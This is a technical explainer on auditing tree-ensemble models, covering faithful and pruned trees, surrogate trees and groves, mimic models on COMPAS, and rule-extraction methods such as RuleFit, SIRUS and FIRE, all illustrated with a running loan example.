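where $R^{-}_{j\ell}$ and $R^{+}_{j\ell}$ are the parts of the region below and above threshold $\ell$ on feature $j$. In words, a uniform region needs no question. Any other region needs one question plus the deeper of the two trees below it, and the algorithm chooses the question that makes this total smallest. To minimise leaves, it counts one leaf for a uniform region and otherwise adds up the leaves of the two parts.

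For the lender's forest, the choice of the first question gives these results:

| First question | Best trees below it | Total depth | Total leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | long: 1 leaf; short: depth 2, 3 leaves | 3 | 4 |
| Income | high: depth 2, 3 leaves; low: depth 1, 2 leaves | 3 | 5 |
| Debt | low: depth 2, 3 leaves; high: depth 1, 2 leaves | 3 | 5 |

All three trees are equally deep, but the first has the fewest leaves. A search for the shallowest tree can therefore return one with more leaves than necessary.

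Several shortcuts keep the search manageable. For example, the algorithm stores the answer for each region to avoid recomputing it when the search reaches the same region by another route. The search reaches "short tenure and high income" whether it splits on tenure first or on income first.

The algorithm can also check whether a region is uniform without inspecting every cell. It splits the region somewhere and solves the two parts. If both are uniform, it compares one cell from each. The whole region is uniform if the two decisions agree, and needs exactly one split if they differ.

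Another shortcut uses the fact that a tree that works for a whole region also works for any part of it, so the region's required depth is at least that of each part. As the algorithm tries higher thresholds on income, the lower part grows and its required depth can only rise or stay level, while the upper part shrinks and its required depth can only fall or stay level. The best threshold is where the two depths cross, and the algorithm can find it by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds, which takes about six trials for 63 thresholds. The required depth of any part is also a lower limit for the whole region, so the algorithm stops trying other questions once its best tree reaches that limit. Halving works only for depth, because the total number of leaves can rise and fall several times as the threshold moves.

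Vidal and Schiffer prove that finding the smallest faithful tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. Like the hardness proofs for explanations, theirs turns a logic problem, in this case 3-SAT, into a forest. The smallest faithful tree is a single "refuse" leaf only if the logic problem has no solution, so a fast way to find that tree would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### How large the exact trees are

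Vidal and Schiffer tested the algorithm on six data sets, using forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. These forests are tiny by commercial standards, with about 51 leaves each. The faithful tree had 567 leaves on average when the algorithm minimised depth, and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On data about breast tumours, 61 leaves in the forest became 2,279 in the shallowest tree and 890 in the tree with the fewest leaves. On COMPAS, a set of records about American criminal defendants, 47 leaves became 37. The difference probably depends on how much the trees in a forest repeat one another. Trees with similar splits merge into one, as two of the lender's trees did because both split on tenure, but combining trees with different splits multiplies the number of leaves.

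Even a tree with 890 leaves can show whether a column affects decisions. If a protected attribute never changes a decision, it cannot appear in the faithful tree with the fewest leaves, since removing the splits on it would give a smaller tree that is still faithful. If it does appear, it changes the decision for at least one combination of column values, although that combination may be impossible for a real person.

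The number of features limits the method more than the number of leaves does. On credit data from FICO, the American scoring company, Vidal and Schiffer found that the running time grew exponentially with the number of features. The formula for regions explains this growth, since each additional feature with three thresholds multiplies the number of regions by ten. For larger cases, they offer a faster heuristic that produces a tree that is still faithful but may not be the smallest.

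### Pruning the tree back to the data

Vidal and Schiffer also prune the exact tree to make it readable. If no training row falls on one side of a split, they delete the split and keep the other side. This brings the average down to 33 leaves, fewer than in the forest itself. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, pruning does not seem to affect the quality of the predictions. But test rows usually come from the same source as the training rows, so few of them fall where pruning has changed anything.

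The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training row, but it is not guaranteed to match it in regions that contain no training rows. Suppose the lender's data contain nobody with short tenure, high income and low debt. Pruning then deletes the question about debt, after which both answers to the question about income lead to refusal, so the tree reduces to "approve if tenure is long". If a well-paid graduate with short tenure and no debts applies, the forest approves the application, but the pruned tree, which the auditor is reading, refuses it.

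An auditor may want to look in such places. Groups that the lender has rarely served are scarce in its records, and combinations of their features may be missing altogether. Counterfactuals raise the same problem because they describe applicants as they might become, and these altered applicants need not resemble anybody in the data. The auditor can reduce the risk by keeping both trees and comparing every leaf of one with every leaf of the other, which reveals all the regions where they disagree. At the average sizes of 227 and 33 leaves, that is about 7,500 pairs, which a computer can compare in a moment.

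Suknaic approximates the forest with a tree of limited depth. He looks for the tree that agrees with the forest on as many cells as possible, weighting each cell by its volume or its share of the data. An exact search found depth-six trees that came within 1 percentage point of the forests' average accuracy, and faster heuristics found trees within 2 points. The exact search still takes time exponential in the number of features.

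### Removing trees without changing a decision

One can also keep the ensemble but make it smaller. When the lender weighted its trees so that tree 2 decided every case, it could have dropped trees 1 and 3 without changing any decision. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that drops as many trees as possible and reweights the rest, while keeping the decision the same for every possible row.

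The method alternates between two programs, a pruner and an oracle. The pruner works with a finite list of rows. For yes-or-no decisions, write $v_m(x) = 1$ if tree $m$ approves row $x$ and $-1$ if it refuses, and write the original ensemble's decision $d(x)$ in the same way. The pruner looks for non-negative weights $w_m$, as few of them above zero as possible, such that

$$d(x_i)\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, v_m(x_i) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every listed row } x_i$$

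The condition means that the new vote falls on the same side as the old one. The 1 only rules out ties, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any decision. The oracle then searches all possible inputs for a row on which the old and new ensembles disagree. If it finds one, it adds the row to the list and the pruner tries again. If it proves that there is none, the two ensembles always make the same decision. The process must end because the number of cells is finite.

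Minimising the number of non-zero weights is slow, so Emine and colleagues also tried minimising the sum of the weights, which is much easier. For ensembles of 50 single-question trees from AdaBoost, an early boosting method, both approaches kept the same number of trees on all but one of 11 data sets. With 1,000 such trees, minimising the sum kept 79 on average. Three methods that prune for accuracy alone were much worse at preserving decisions. When they had to cut 100 trees to the same size, the best of them agreed with the original ensemble on only 88 per cent of test rows.

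Some of the reductions are less impressive than they look. On COMPAS, 13 of the 1,000 trees were enough, and on the FICO data 18 were. But these versions of the data have only 12 and 17 columns, all of them yes-or-no, so trees with a single split have only 12 or 17 possible splits, and most of the thousand are repeats. The reduction is still useful to an auditor, because 13 trees with two leaves each have at most 8,192 combinations of leaves, and a computer can try them all.

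Fewer trees can be removed when the trees are deeper. Emine and colleagues kept about a fifth of the trees in ensembles of 200 trees with one question each, but with trees of depth three they had to keep between 59 and 68 per cent, depending on the type of ensemble. In the lender's forest, no tree can be removed, whatever weights the others get, because only tree 1 uses income, only tree 2 uses debt, and without tree 3 the vote could not distinguish long tenure from high income. Yet a single tree with four leaves would make the same decisions as the whole forest.

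*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit by creating new trees before pruning. The program keeps adding trees that make a smaller ensemble possible and stops when no further tree would help. It then removes the trees it no longer needs. If the lender allowed trees of depth three, the program could add the four-leaf tree and drop the three original trees.

Reweighting changes the scores, often drastically. In one pruned ensemble for the FICO data, a tree's weight rose from about 30 to about 1,300. An auditor who wants to know how close an applicant came to approval therefore cannot use the pruned version. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that preserves the scores as well. It replaces each tree with its smallest equivalent, merges trees that always agree and adds up their weights.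 On AdaBoost ensembles of 100 trees of depth three, this took less than a second and left 20 per cent of the leaves on COMPAS, 78 per cent on the FICO data and 97 per cent on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, where no two trees were equivalent. The method requires trees whose leaves output only yes or no, which excludes XGBoost and similar programs.

### Which inputs should count

An exact method has to match the forest on every possible row, including rows that make no sense. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) examines some of these. One, for the COMPAS data, describes a person with no prior offences and also more than three. Another, for a set of census records, describes someone who has never married and is somebody's wife. Preserving the ensemble's decisions on such rows takes extra trees and has no benefit, because no such people exist.

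Yajima and Matsui therefore guarantee identical decisions only for plausible rows. They fit a simple statistical model to the training data, in which each feature depends on at most one other. They use this model to score how unusual a row is. They also score a separate set of rows and use those scores to set a cut-off, so that a new person from the same population will score below it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 such rows and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. The oracle searches only among rows that score below the cut-off.

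Across 12 data sets, the method removed an average of 45 per cent of the trees when $\alpha$ was 0.05 and 68 per cent when it was 0.8. The pruned ensembles still agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of test rows. At $\alpha = 0.8$, however, the method guarantees agreement for only a fifth of future applicants, and the higher agreement was only observed on these data sets. People with unusual combinations of features are the most likely to fall outside the guarantee, which also weakens if the population changes.

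Akkerman and colleagues also exclude implausible rows, and let the user exclude rows on which the ensemble's vote is close. They argue that equally accurate models often disagree about such cases, so preserving the original decision may only preserve an arbitrary choice. This is reasonable for a company that wants a smaller model, but it is a poor fit for an audit, because an applicant whom the lender refused by one vote has the strongest interest in knowing why.

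### What sizes are within reach

Exact pruning works on ensembles of 1,000 single-question trees, although the slowest case Emine and colleagues describe, a housing dataset, took about seven and a half hours. With trees of depth three, they went up to 200 trees. On the same housing data, their exact pruner could remove only about one of 50 depth-three XGBoost trees.

Limiting the guarantee to plausible rows has not yet made the method practical for much larger ensembles. Yajima and Matsui tried up to 50 trees and depths of up to five, with $\alpha$ at 0.8. For 30 trees, the average running time rose from 4 seconds at depth two to 16 minutes at depth five. At that depth, the method removed practically nothing on six of the 12 data sets. Akkerman and colleagues report an oracle that finds disagreements several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones, which may raise these limits. A commercial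 model with 500 trees of depth six is still much larger than the ensembles in these experiments.

An auditor who receives a supposedly identical smaller model should also check whether the oracle finished its search. Yajima and Matsui point out that if the program reaches its time limit without finding a disagreement, one may still exist.

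## Approximating a forest with one tree or a few

It is usually impractical to build a single tree that always makes the same decisions as a forest of 500 deep trees, so an auditor has to accept a surrogate that agrees with the forest most of the time. Three common ways to get one are to fit a new tree to the forest's predictions, to choose the tree in the forest that is closest on average to all the others, and to build an artificial tree from splits that occur in the forest.

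### Fitting, choosing and building

To fit a surrogate tree, the auditor runs the forest on a set of rows and replaces the recorded outcomes with the forest's outputs. The usual greedy algorithm then grows a small tree that predicts those outputs. This requires only queries and works for any model, including boosted trees. On the lender's eight kinds of applicant, a surrogate with no size limit is the four-leaf tree that matches the forest exactly. Limited to one split, the surrogate splits on tenure and is the same as tree 3. Because the algorithm uses only the forest's outputs, the surrogate may split on different features from the forest. If a table contains both salary and income tax, the forest might split on salary and the surrogate on tax, with nearly the same predictions.

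The most representative tree is the one with the smallest average distance to the other trees in the forest. Finding it requires the model file. This approach makes little sense for boosted trees, where each tree only corrects the ones before it.

One can measure the distance between two trees by how often their predictions differ, or by which features they use and how near the top. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) use a distance of the latter type, called weighted splitting variables. It starts with a usage score for each feature $v$ in tree $i$:

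$$U_i(v) = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k \in S_i(v)} 2^{\,1-\ell_k}$$

Here $S_i(v)$ is the set of splits in the tree that use feature $v$, $\ell_k$ is the level of split $k$ (the root is level 1), and $L_i$ is the deepest level. A split at the root counts 1, a split one level down counts one half, and so on. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their usage scores:

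$$d(T_i, T_j) = \sum_{v} \big(U_i(v) - U_j(v)\big)^2$$

Tree 1 splits on tenure at the root and on income one level down, so its scores are 1/2 for tenure, 1/4 for income and 0 for debt. Tree 2 scores 1 for debt, and tree 3 scores 1 for tenure. The distance between trees 1 and 3 is (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 0.31. Between trees 1 and 2 it is 1.31, and between trees 2 and 3 it is 2. Tree 1 has the smallest average distance, so it is the most representative.

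Each split in a random forest considers only a random subset of the features, so even the forest's most representative tree may begin with a split that has little to do with the outcome. Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues, in *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures*, warn that such early splits can mislead readers, and propose building an artificial tree instead. Their algorithm tries every split in the forest as a one-split tree and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to the forest's trees. It then adds one split at a time in the same way until no addition reduces the distance. Each leaf predicts the average or most common outcome of the training rows that reach it.

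For the lender, the algorithm starts with tenure, whose average distance is 0.77, against 1.10 for debt and 1.60 for income. Adding a question about debt on one side reduces the distance to 0.42, while a question about income would reduce it only to 0.54. A third question does not reduce it further. The measure leaves out branches and thresholds, so it does not determine whether the question about debt belongs under long or short tenure. Suppose the algorithm puts it under short tenure, and the artificial tree approves applicants with long tenure and refuses those with short tenure and high debt. The tree then matches the forest on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, whether it approves or refuses those with short tenure and low debt.

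| Surrogate | Features it uses | Average distance to the three trees | Decisions matched | Applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | tenure, income | 0.54 | 7 of 8 | short tenure, high income, high debt |
| Tree 2 | debt | 1.10 | 5 of 8 | long tenure, high debt; short tenure, low income, low debt |
| Tree 3 | tenure | 0.77 | 7 of 8 | short tenure, high income, low debt |
| Artificial tree | tenure, debt | 0.42 | 7 of 8 | short tenure, low debt, at one of the two income levels |

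### How high fidelity can hide a feature

Tree 1, tree 3 and the artificial tree all have a fidelity of 87.5 per cent if the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. But tree 1 doesn't use debt, the artificial tree doesn't use income, and tree 3 uses neither, although the forest's decision for applicants with short tenure depends entirely on income and debt. Tree 1 disagrees with the forest only on applicants like Ben, who has a high income and high debt. An auditor who relied on tree 1 would conclude that Ben's income was enough for approval and that his debt was irrelevant, when his debt was one of the two reasons the forest refused him.

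A fidelity of 87.5 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rule "approve everybody", which uses no features, matches the forest on five of the eight kinds. If the forest approves 95 per cent of a lender's applicants, that rule has a fidelity of 95 per cent.

For scores, Szepannek, in *Explanation Groves*, uses a measure with this comparison built in:

$$\Upsilon = 1 - \frac{E\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]}{E\big[(f(X)-\bar f)^2\big]}$$

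where $f$ is the ensemble's score, $g$ is the surrogate's and $\bar f$ is the ensemble's average score. A perfect surrogate gets 1, and one that gives everybody the average score gets 0. Tree 1 gets −0.07 on the lender's forest, slightly worse than the average, mainly because it gives Ben a score of 1 and the forest gives him 1/3. A fitted tree that asks only about tenure, and gives a score of 0.83 for long tenure and 0.33 for short, gets 0.60. Both match the forest's decision for seven kinds of applicant. So an auditor should ask whether a reported fidelity refers to scores or decisions.

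Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods on 11 simulations and 67 real data sets. They measured how closely each surrogate matched the forest's predictions and how closely it matched the forest's use of features. A surrogate's results on the two measures often differed. On the real data, most representative trees matched the use of features best, but their predictions of numerical outcomes were comparatively far from the forest's. In the classification simulations, a tree fitted directly to the recorded outcomes was among the closest to the forest's predictions, although it was trained without using the forest. A surrogate's predictions may therefore be close to the forest's only because both models learned from the same data.

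The most representative trees could also be very large. In one simulation, they had as many as 671 splits, while artificial trees had three or four. The most representative trees in that simulation also used all 92 features that had no effect on the outcome. Mairhöfer and colleagues consider this a flaw because it makes an explanation misleading about the world. But an auditor would want to know that a forest relies on irrelevant columns, and an artificial tree built only from preselected features could hide this.

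### Groves

*Can't see the forest for the trees* (Szepannek and von Holt, 2024) proposes explaining a forest with a "grove" of a few trees, so that the auditor can choose how much complexity to accept for a closer match. In Szepannek's later version, a boosting algorithm fits trees with one split each to the forest's predictions, and the explanation is their sum. He applied it to a forest of 500 trees and 80,331 splits that predicts house prices in the Boston area. Six rules reached a fidelity of 0.84 and fewer than 20 reached about 0.9, but reaching 0.95 required more than 80.

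For the lender, a grove with one rule per feature does better than any single tree in the table. It starts from the average of 1.75 votes, then adds or subtracts 0.75 for tenure, 0.5 for debt and 0.25 for income. With a threshold of 1.5 votes, it makes all eight decisions correctly, and its fidelity to the score is 0.93. But the grove always adds 0.25 votes for a high income, whereas income doesn't affect the forest's score when tenure is long. A sum of one-question rules can't represent this dependence between features.

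### Clusters of trees

One can also sort the forest's trees into groups and choose one tree from each, without fitting new rules. Sondag and colleagues argue that a single summary oversimplifies a forest, and their software displays clusters of similar trees. Their distance measure includes the split thresholds, which a measure based on weighted splitting variables ignores. It pairs each rule in one tree with the closest rule in the other that leads to the same decision, and compares the ranges of values that the two rules allow. If one rule covers incomes from 20,000 to 50,000 and the other from 30,000 to 50,000, they overlap on two thirds of the wider range, so their distance on income is one third. The program averages these distances over the features, and then over the rules in the first tree.

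For each cluster, the software shows how often the trees use each feature at each level. It also matches every rule in the cluster to the nearest rule of the representative tree and shades the ranges of values that the rules cover, so the rules of less typical trees stay visible. In the lender's forest, tree 2 would form its own cluster, and debt would appear in the display.

Kronziel and colleagues tested whether such clusters make good surrogates. They grew forests of 500 trees, measured the distances between trees with weighted splitting variables, and grouped the trees into one to ten clusters. For each cluster, they either picked the most representative tree or built an artificial one, then averaged the predictions across clusters. For comparison, they used the most representative trees of the unclustered forest and trees drawn at random.

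They ran two simulations, each with 100 features and 100 repetitions. In one, four features had simple additive effects and 12 others were correlated with relevant or irrelevant features. In the other, eight features had non-linear and combined effects. In both simulations, ensembles of artificial trees were closer to the forest than the other ensembles of the same size, especially with only a few trees. The artificial trees rarely used irrelevant features, and their predictions varied less between repetitions. In the additive simulation, a single artificial tree also predicted the outcome better than a single representative tree, but in larger ensembles the representative trees were more accurate.

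Results on real data were less favourable to artificial trees. Kronziel and colleagues started with 33 data sets with numerical outcomes and kept 19, mostly excluding those on which the forest predicted poorly. They could compare artificial trees on only 14 because some runs on the other five exceeded the 15-hour limit. On most data sets, the most representative trees from the clusters were closest to the forest and predicted the outcome more accurately. Artificial trees had fewer leaves, and in small ensembles their predictions were often more stable. The simulations probably suited artificial trees because most of the 100 features were irrelevant and the algorithm could filter them out, whereas real tables tend to contain fewer irrelevant features.

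For all methods, adding trees generally improved fidelity, accuracy and stability. But larger ensembles generally did worse on a criterion that also penalises the number of leaves, so by that measure the gains did not make up for the extra leaves to read. Ten trees drawn at random often did nearly as well as ten representative ones, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from averaging.

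To find out what clustering contributed, Kronziel and colleagues also built artificial trees from random groups of trees. In the simulations, clusters of similar trees gave surrogates that were closer to the forest and more stable than those from random groups. On the real data, the surrogates from clusters were often closer to the forest too, clearly so on four data sets, but they were not consistently more accurate or stable. Unlike the clusters, the random groups were about equal in size, so size may account for part of the difference.

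Kronziel and colleagues give every representative the same weight, whether its cluster contains 10 trees or 300, which can distort the vote. If the lender's trees 1 and 3 form one cluster, represented by tree 1, and tree 2 forms its own, the two representatives use all three features and their fidelity to the score is 0.73. But tree 2 now has half of the vote instead of a third, and the two trees tie on four of the eight kinds of applicant.

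### Distill and compare

Surrogates can also help an auditor who has neither the model file nor permission to submit queries. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) assumed that the auditor has only a table of people, the scores they received and what happened to them afterwards. They used the same rows and features to train a mimic model, which predicts the scores, and an outcome model, which predicts what happened. If the mimic assigns more risk to a feature value than the outcome model does, the scoring model may be treating people with that value more harshly than their outcomes justify.

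Tan and colleagues used two models that were each a sum of one curve per feature, in some cases with extra terms for pairs of features, so they could compare the models curve by curve. They did not use trees because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

They first tried the method on two scores whose make-up was known. The first was a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three features. The mimic recovered those weights and gave the other features no weight. The second was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features. The police said they had used eight of them, and the mimic gave weight only to those eight.

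They then studied COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. The mimic and the outcome model showed similar effects for prior offences. But the mimic assigned more risk to African American defendants, and less to white ones, than the outcomes justified. It also assigned low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, for whom the outcome model's risk was highest.

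These findings are tentative because the mimic was not very faithful. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest trained as a mimic did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked features that COMPAS used. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. A missing feature related to race could therefore explain some of the difference between the groups. Tan and colleagues also point out that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

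They recommend including protected attributes in the mimic even if the scoring model does not use them, and they treat a flat curve for race as a sign that the model is not biased by race. This inference is unsafe because a flat curve shows only that the attribute does not help predict the score once the other columns are included. In the loan example, each of the lender's trees uses at most two features, so a mimic with curves and pair terms can reproduce the score exactly from tenure, income and debt. If the auditor added a column for age, its curve would be flat, even though the forest approves older applicants far more often because tenure is a proxy for age.

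A close match also doesn't guarantee that a mimic relies on the right features, as the Chicago mimic did. In the 2026 comparison of 12 methods, Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted linear models to forests' predictions. In simulations with linear effects, the linear models matched the predictions closely but matched the forests' use of features poorly.

### Why surrogates change when the data change

When two splits are almost equally good, a few different rows can change which one the greedy algorithm chooses. A different split near the top sends different rows down each branch, so the later splits change as well. Suppose an auditor fits a surrogate with at most two questions to the lender's decisions, and the first question is about tenure. If all kinds of applicants are equally common, income and debt are tied for the next question among applicants with short tenure. One extra applicant like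 Ben makes the algorithm choose debt, and one extra applicant with low income and low debt makes it choose income. Two auditors whose samples differed by one person could disagree about which feature matters.

An auditor who can query the forest can reduce this problem by having it label many more rows. This doesn't help if the lender retrains the forest, because the model that the surrogate imitates has changed too.

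Artificial trees seem to be more consistent than ordinary trees, since they draw on the splits of the whole forest. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, compared the two on 21 data sets, refitting both on different parts of the data. The artificial trees chose features more consistently on almost all the data sets. On data about 3,683 participants in an American health survey, they chose nearly the same features every time. Ordinary trees were slightly more accurate on some data sets. Both kinds of tree predicted recorded outcomes, so the results don't show how faithful either is to a forest. A stable surrogate can also be consistently incomplete, as the lender's artificial tree is when it leaves out income.

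An auditor can check whether a surrogate tree is unstable by refitting it on, say, 100 resamples of the data and counting how many of the resulting trees use each feature. If 55 trees use debt and 45 use income, the auditor shouldn't dismiss either feature.

### Which fidelity figures to ask for

Kronziel and colleagues summarise fidelity as one average error per data set, as is common. An audit needs more detail, starting with how closely the surrogate matches the forest on rows not used to fit it, and how much better it does than a constant prediction.

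Fidelity should also be broken down by group. In the age example, the rule "approve if tenure is long" matches the forest for 84 per cent of applicants over 50 but only 60 per cent of those under 28. If one applicant in ten is under 28 and the rest are over 50, overall fidelity is about 82 per cent, which hides the difference. The rule also overstates the age gap in approvals. It approves nobody under 28 and 60 per cent of those over 50, a gap of 60 percentage points, while the forest approves 40 and 76 per cent, a gap of 36 points.

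Fidelity near the threshold is also useful to measure. Clear cases raise average fidelity, because a small error in the score changes the decision only when the score is close to the threshold. In the lender's forest, five of the eight kinds of applicant would get the opposite decision if one tree changed its vote. Trees 1 and 3 each match the forest on four of these five and on all three of the others.

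Fidelity on the training data is also weak evidence of how well the two models agree on unusual applicants, such as the well-paid graduate in the pruning example, whom the forest approved and the pruned tree refused. An auditor with query access can make up such rows, for example by altering refused applicants, and compare the two models on them.

For each feature that a surrogate leaves out, an auditor can check whether the forest relies on it by changing its value in real rows and counting how many of the forest's decisions change. In the loan example, the forest refuses Ben but approves him if his debt is lowered, while tree 1 approves him either way.

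## Extracting a short list of rules from a forest

A surrogate tree has to fit a forest's behaviour into one series of questions. An auditor can instead keep a few of the forest's own rules and discard the rest. This is possible because the score of any tree ensemble is a weighted sum of rules:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k} w_k \, r_k(x)$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is 1 if the person meets the conditions of rule $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the amount the rule adds to the score. The lender's three trees have seven leaves and so seven rules. Three of them end in refusal and add no votes, and two of the other four are the same rule, "tenure is long". The whole forest therefore comes down to three rules:

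| Rule | Votes |
|---|---|
| tenure is long | 2 |
| tenure is short and income is high | 1 |
| debt is low | 1 |

The forest approves anyone with at least two votes.

Larger ensembles have too many rules to list, so an extraction method chooses a few and refits their weights to make up for the missing ones. Suppose the auditor allows only two rules for the lender's model. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the pair that best reproduces the vote counts is "tenure is long" and "debt is low". Everyone starts with 0.5 votes, long tenure adds 1.5 and low debt adds 1. The list's fidelity to the score is 0.87. But all applicants with short tenure and low debt get 1.5 votes, halfway between refusal and approval, and the list omits income, which decides their cases.

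### Earlier methods

The best-known extraction method is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, describe in full. It takes a rule from every node below the root, so it collects shortened paths as well as complete ones. A tree with six leaves gives ten rules, and 500 such trees give 5,000. For a numerical outcome $y$, RuleFit then looks for the weights $a_k$ that minimise

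$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\Big(y_i - a_0 - \sum_k a_k r_k(x_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |a_k|$$

RuleFit chooses a weight for each rule by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, called the lasso, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It can also include the features themselves as linear terms, because approximating a steady effect of income, for example, would otherwise take many rules.

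On 100 simulated data sets, RuleFit was on average slightly more accurate than boosted ensembles of 500 trees, but it typically kept about a tenth of the rules, or about 500. A larger $\lambda$ shortens the list, but it also shrinks the weights of the remaining rules, which makes the predictions worse. The lasso also handles near-duplicate rules badly, and *FIRE* (Liu and Mazumder, 2023) found many such pairs in an ensemble of 500 shallow trees. In the lender's forest, the penalty is the same whether one copy of "tenure is long" gets two votes or two copies get one each. When the copies differ slightly, chance variation in the data can determine which one the lasso keeps.

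Node Harvest, from 2010, gives rules non-negative weights, and the weights of the rules that cover each training row must add up to one. Each prediction is then a weighted average of group averages. Ben, the refused applicant, belongs to the group with short tenure and high income (average score 0.50) and the group with high debt (average score 0.42). If those were his only two groups and had equal weight, his score would be 0.46. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), the method gives sparse and accurate models. But in the comparison of 12 methods by Mairhöfer and colleagues, its models had up to 103 components in the median run of a simulation, and the software failed completely on 15 of the 28 real data sets with numerical outcomes.

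inTrees, which Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, introduced, produces an ordered list instead of a sum. It first shortens each rule by dropping any condition whose removal hardly raises the rule's error. It then picks the rule with the lowest error on the training data, sets aside the people it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. Ties go to the rule that covers more people, and then to the shorter one. Suppose that the lender's records agree with the forest's decisions, that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and that each rule starts with its tree's verdict. The result is:

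1. If tenure is long, approve.
2. Otherwise, if debt is high, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if income is high, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

This list matches the forest on all eight kinds of applicant, but its lines have to be read in order. Ben has a high income, so the third line seems to approve him, but the second line has already refused him.

Deng compared inTrees with an ordinary decision tree on 20 data sets. inTrees made significantly fewer errors on 13 and significantly more on five, including a set of German credit records, where its error rate was 28.6 per cent and the decision tree's was 27.4 per cent. Because inTrees judges rules by recorded outcomes, its rules won't necessarily match the forest's predictions, but in practice they often do. Among the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues tested on 39 classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for matching the forest's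 predictions. For numerical outcomes, it was among the worst predictors.

In *SIRUS* (2019), Bénard, Biau and colleagues found that RuleFit and Node Harvest give quite different lists of rules when rerun on the same data, because both grow their trees partly at random. SIRUS grows a forest whose trees can split each feature only at a few fixed points, typically its deciles. Nearby thresholds such as 29,800 and 30,100 then tend to merge, so the same rule can recur in many trees. SIRUS keeps the most frequent rules, drops redundant ones, and averages the predictions of the rest. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to numerical outcomes, with about the same accuracy as other rule methods and shorter, more stable lists.

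On records of 887 passengers of the *Titanic*, SIRUS produced a list of seven rules with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.87 for a random forest. When Bénard and colleagues refitted the list on different parts of the data, five or six of the seven rules stayed the same on average. The weakness of SIRUS for an auditor is that it can leave out rules that recur rarely but matter a great deal to a few people. Recurrence is also an imperfect sign of relevance. Deng simulated a game in which a team of ten players, drawn from 20, wins if it includes exactly one of players 1 and 2. The four combinations of these two players each appeared in about 4 per cent of the forest's rules. The irrelevant combination "player 5 is in and player 12 is out" appeared almost as often, in 3.4 per cent.

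FIRE, the method of Liu and Mazumder, keeps RuleFit's weighted sum but changes the penalty. For a weight $w$ it is

$$P(w) = \begin{cases} \lambda|w| - \dfrac{w^2}{2c} & \text{if } |w| \le c\lambda \\[4pt] \dfrac{c\lambda^2}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a setting greater than 1. The penalty stops growing once a weight is large enough, so FIRE can delete weak rules without shrinking strong ones. An optional second penalty favours neighbouring leaves of the same tree, whose rules share most of their conditions and are therefore quicker to read together.

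Liu and Mazumder compared lists of fewer than 15 rules on 25 data sets. FIRE's median test error was 46 per cent lower than RuleFit's and 18 per cent lower than SIRUS's. They also predicted how many households in an area would answer the American census. Ten rules from FIRE had the same error as the full forest of 500 trees, whereas 11 rules from RuleFit had an error 44 per cent higher. But FIRE can only keep or discard a complete path, so rules from trees of depth seven are long. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* points out that the user also cannot set the number of rules directly.

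### A budget for rules and conditions

Liu and colleagues remove both limits. Their method gives each node $i$ of each tree $t$ a switch $z_i^t$, which is 1 if the list includes the rule that ends at that node, and a weight $w_i^t$. It then solves

$$\min_{z,\,w} \;\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\| y - \sum_{t}\sum_{i} M_i^t w_i^t \Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} (w_i^t)^2$$

subject to

$$\sum_{j \in C_i^t} z_j^t \le |C_i^t|\,(1 - z_i^t), \qquad \sum_{t}\sum_{i} a_i^t z_i^t \le K, \qquad (1 - z_i^t)\,w_i^t = 0, \qquad z_i^t \in \{0,1\}$$

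In the objective, $y$ holds the recorded outcomes minus their average. The column $M_i^t$ holds the node's average outcome for the people who reach it, and zero for everyone else. The second term discourages extreme weights and is included mainly to make the problem easier to solve.

In the first constraint, $C_i^t$ is the set of nodes below node $i$. If the list includes the rule at node $i$, the right-hand side is zero, so the list can't include the rule at any node in $C_i^t$. In the lender's tree 1, the list can include "tenure is short" or its extension "tenure is short and income is high", but not both. The method can therefore shorten a rule by stopping partway down a path. The constraint applies only within one tree, so the list could still include the extension from tree 1 and "tenure is short" from tree 3.

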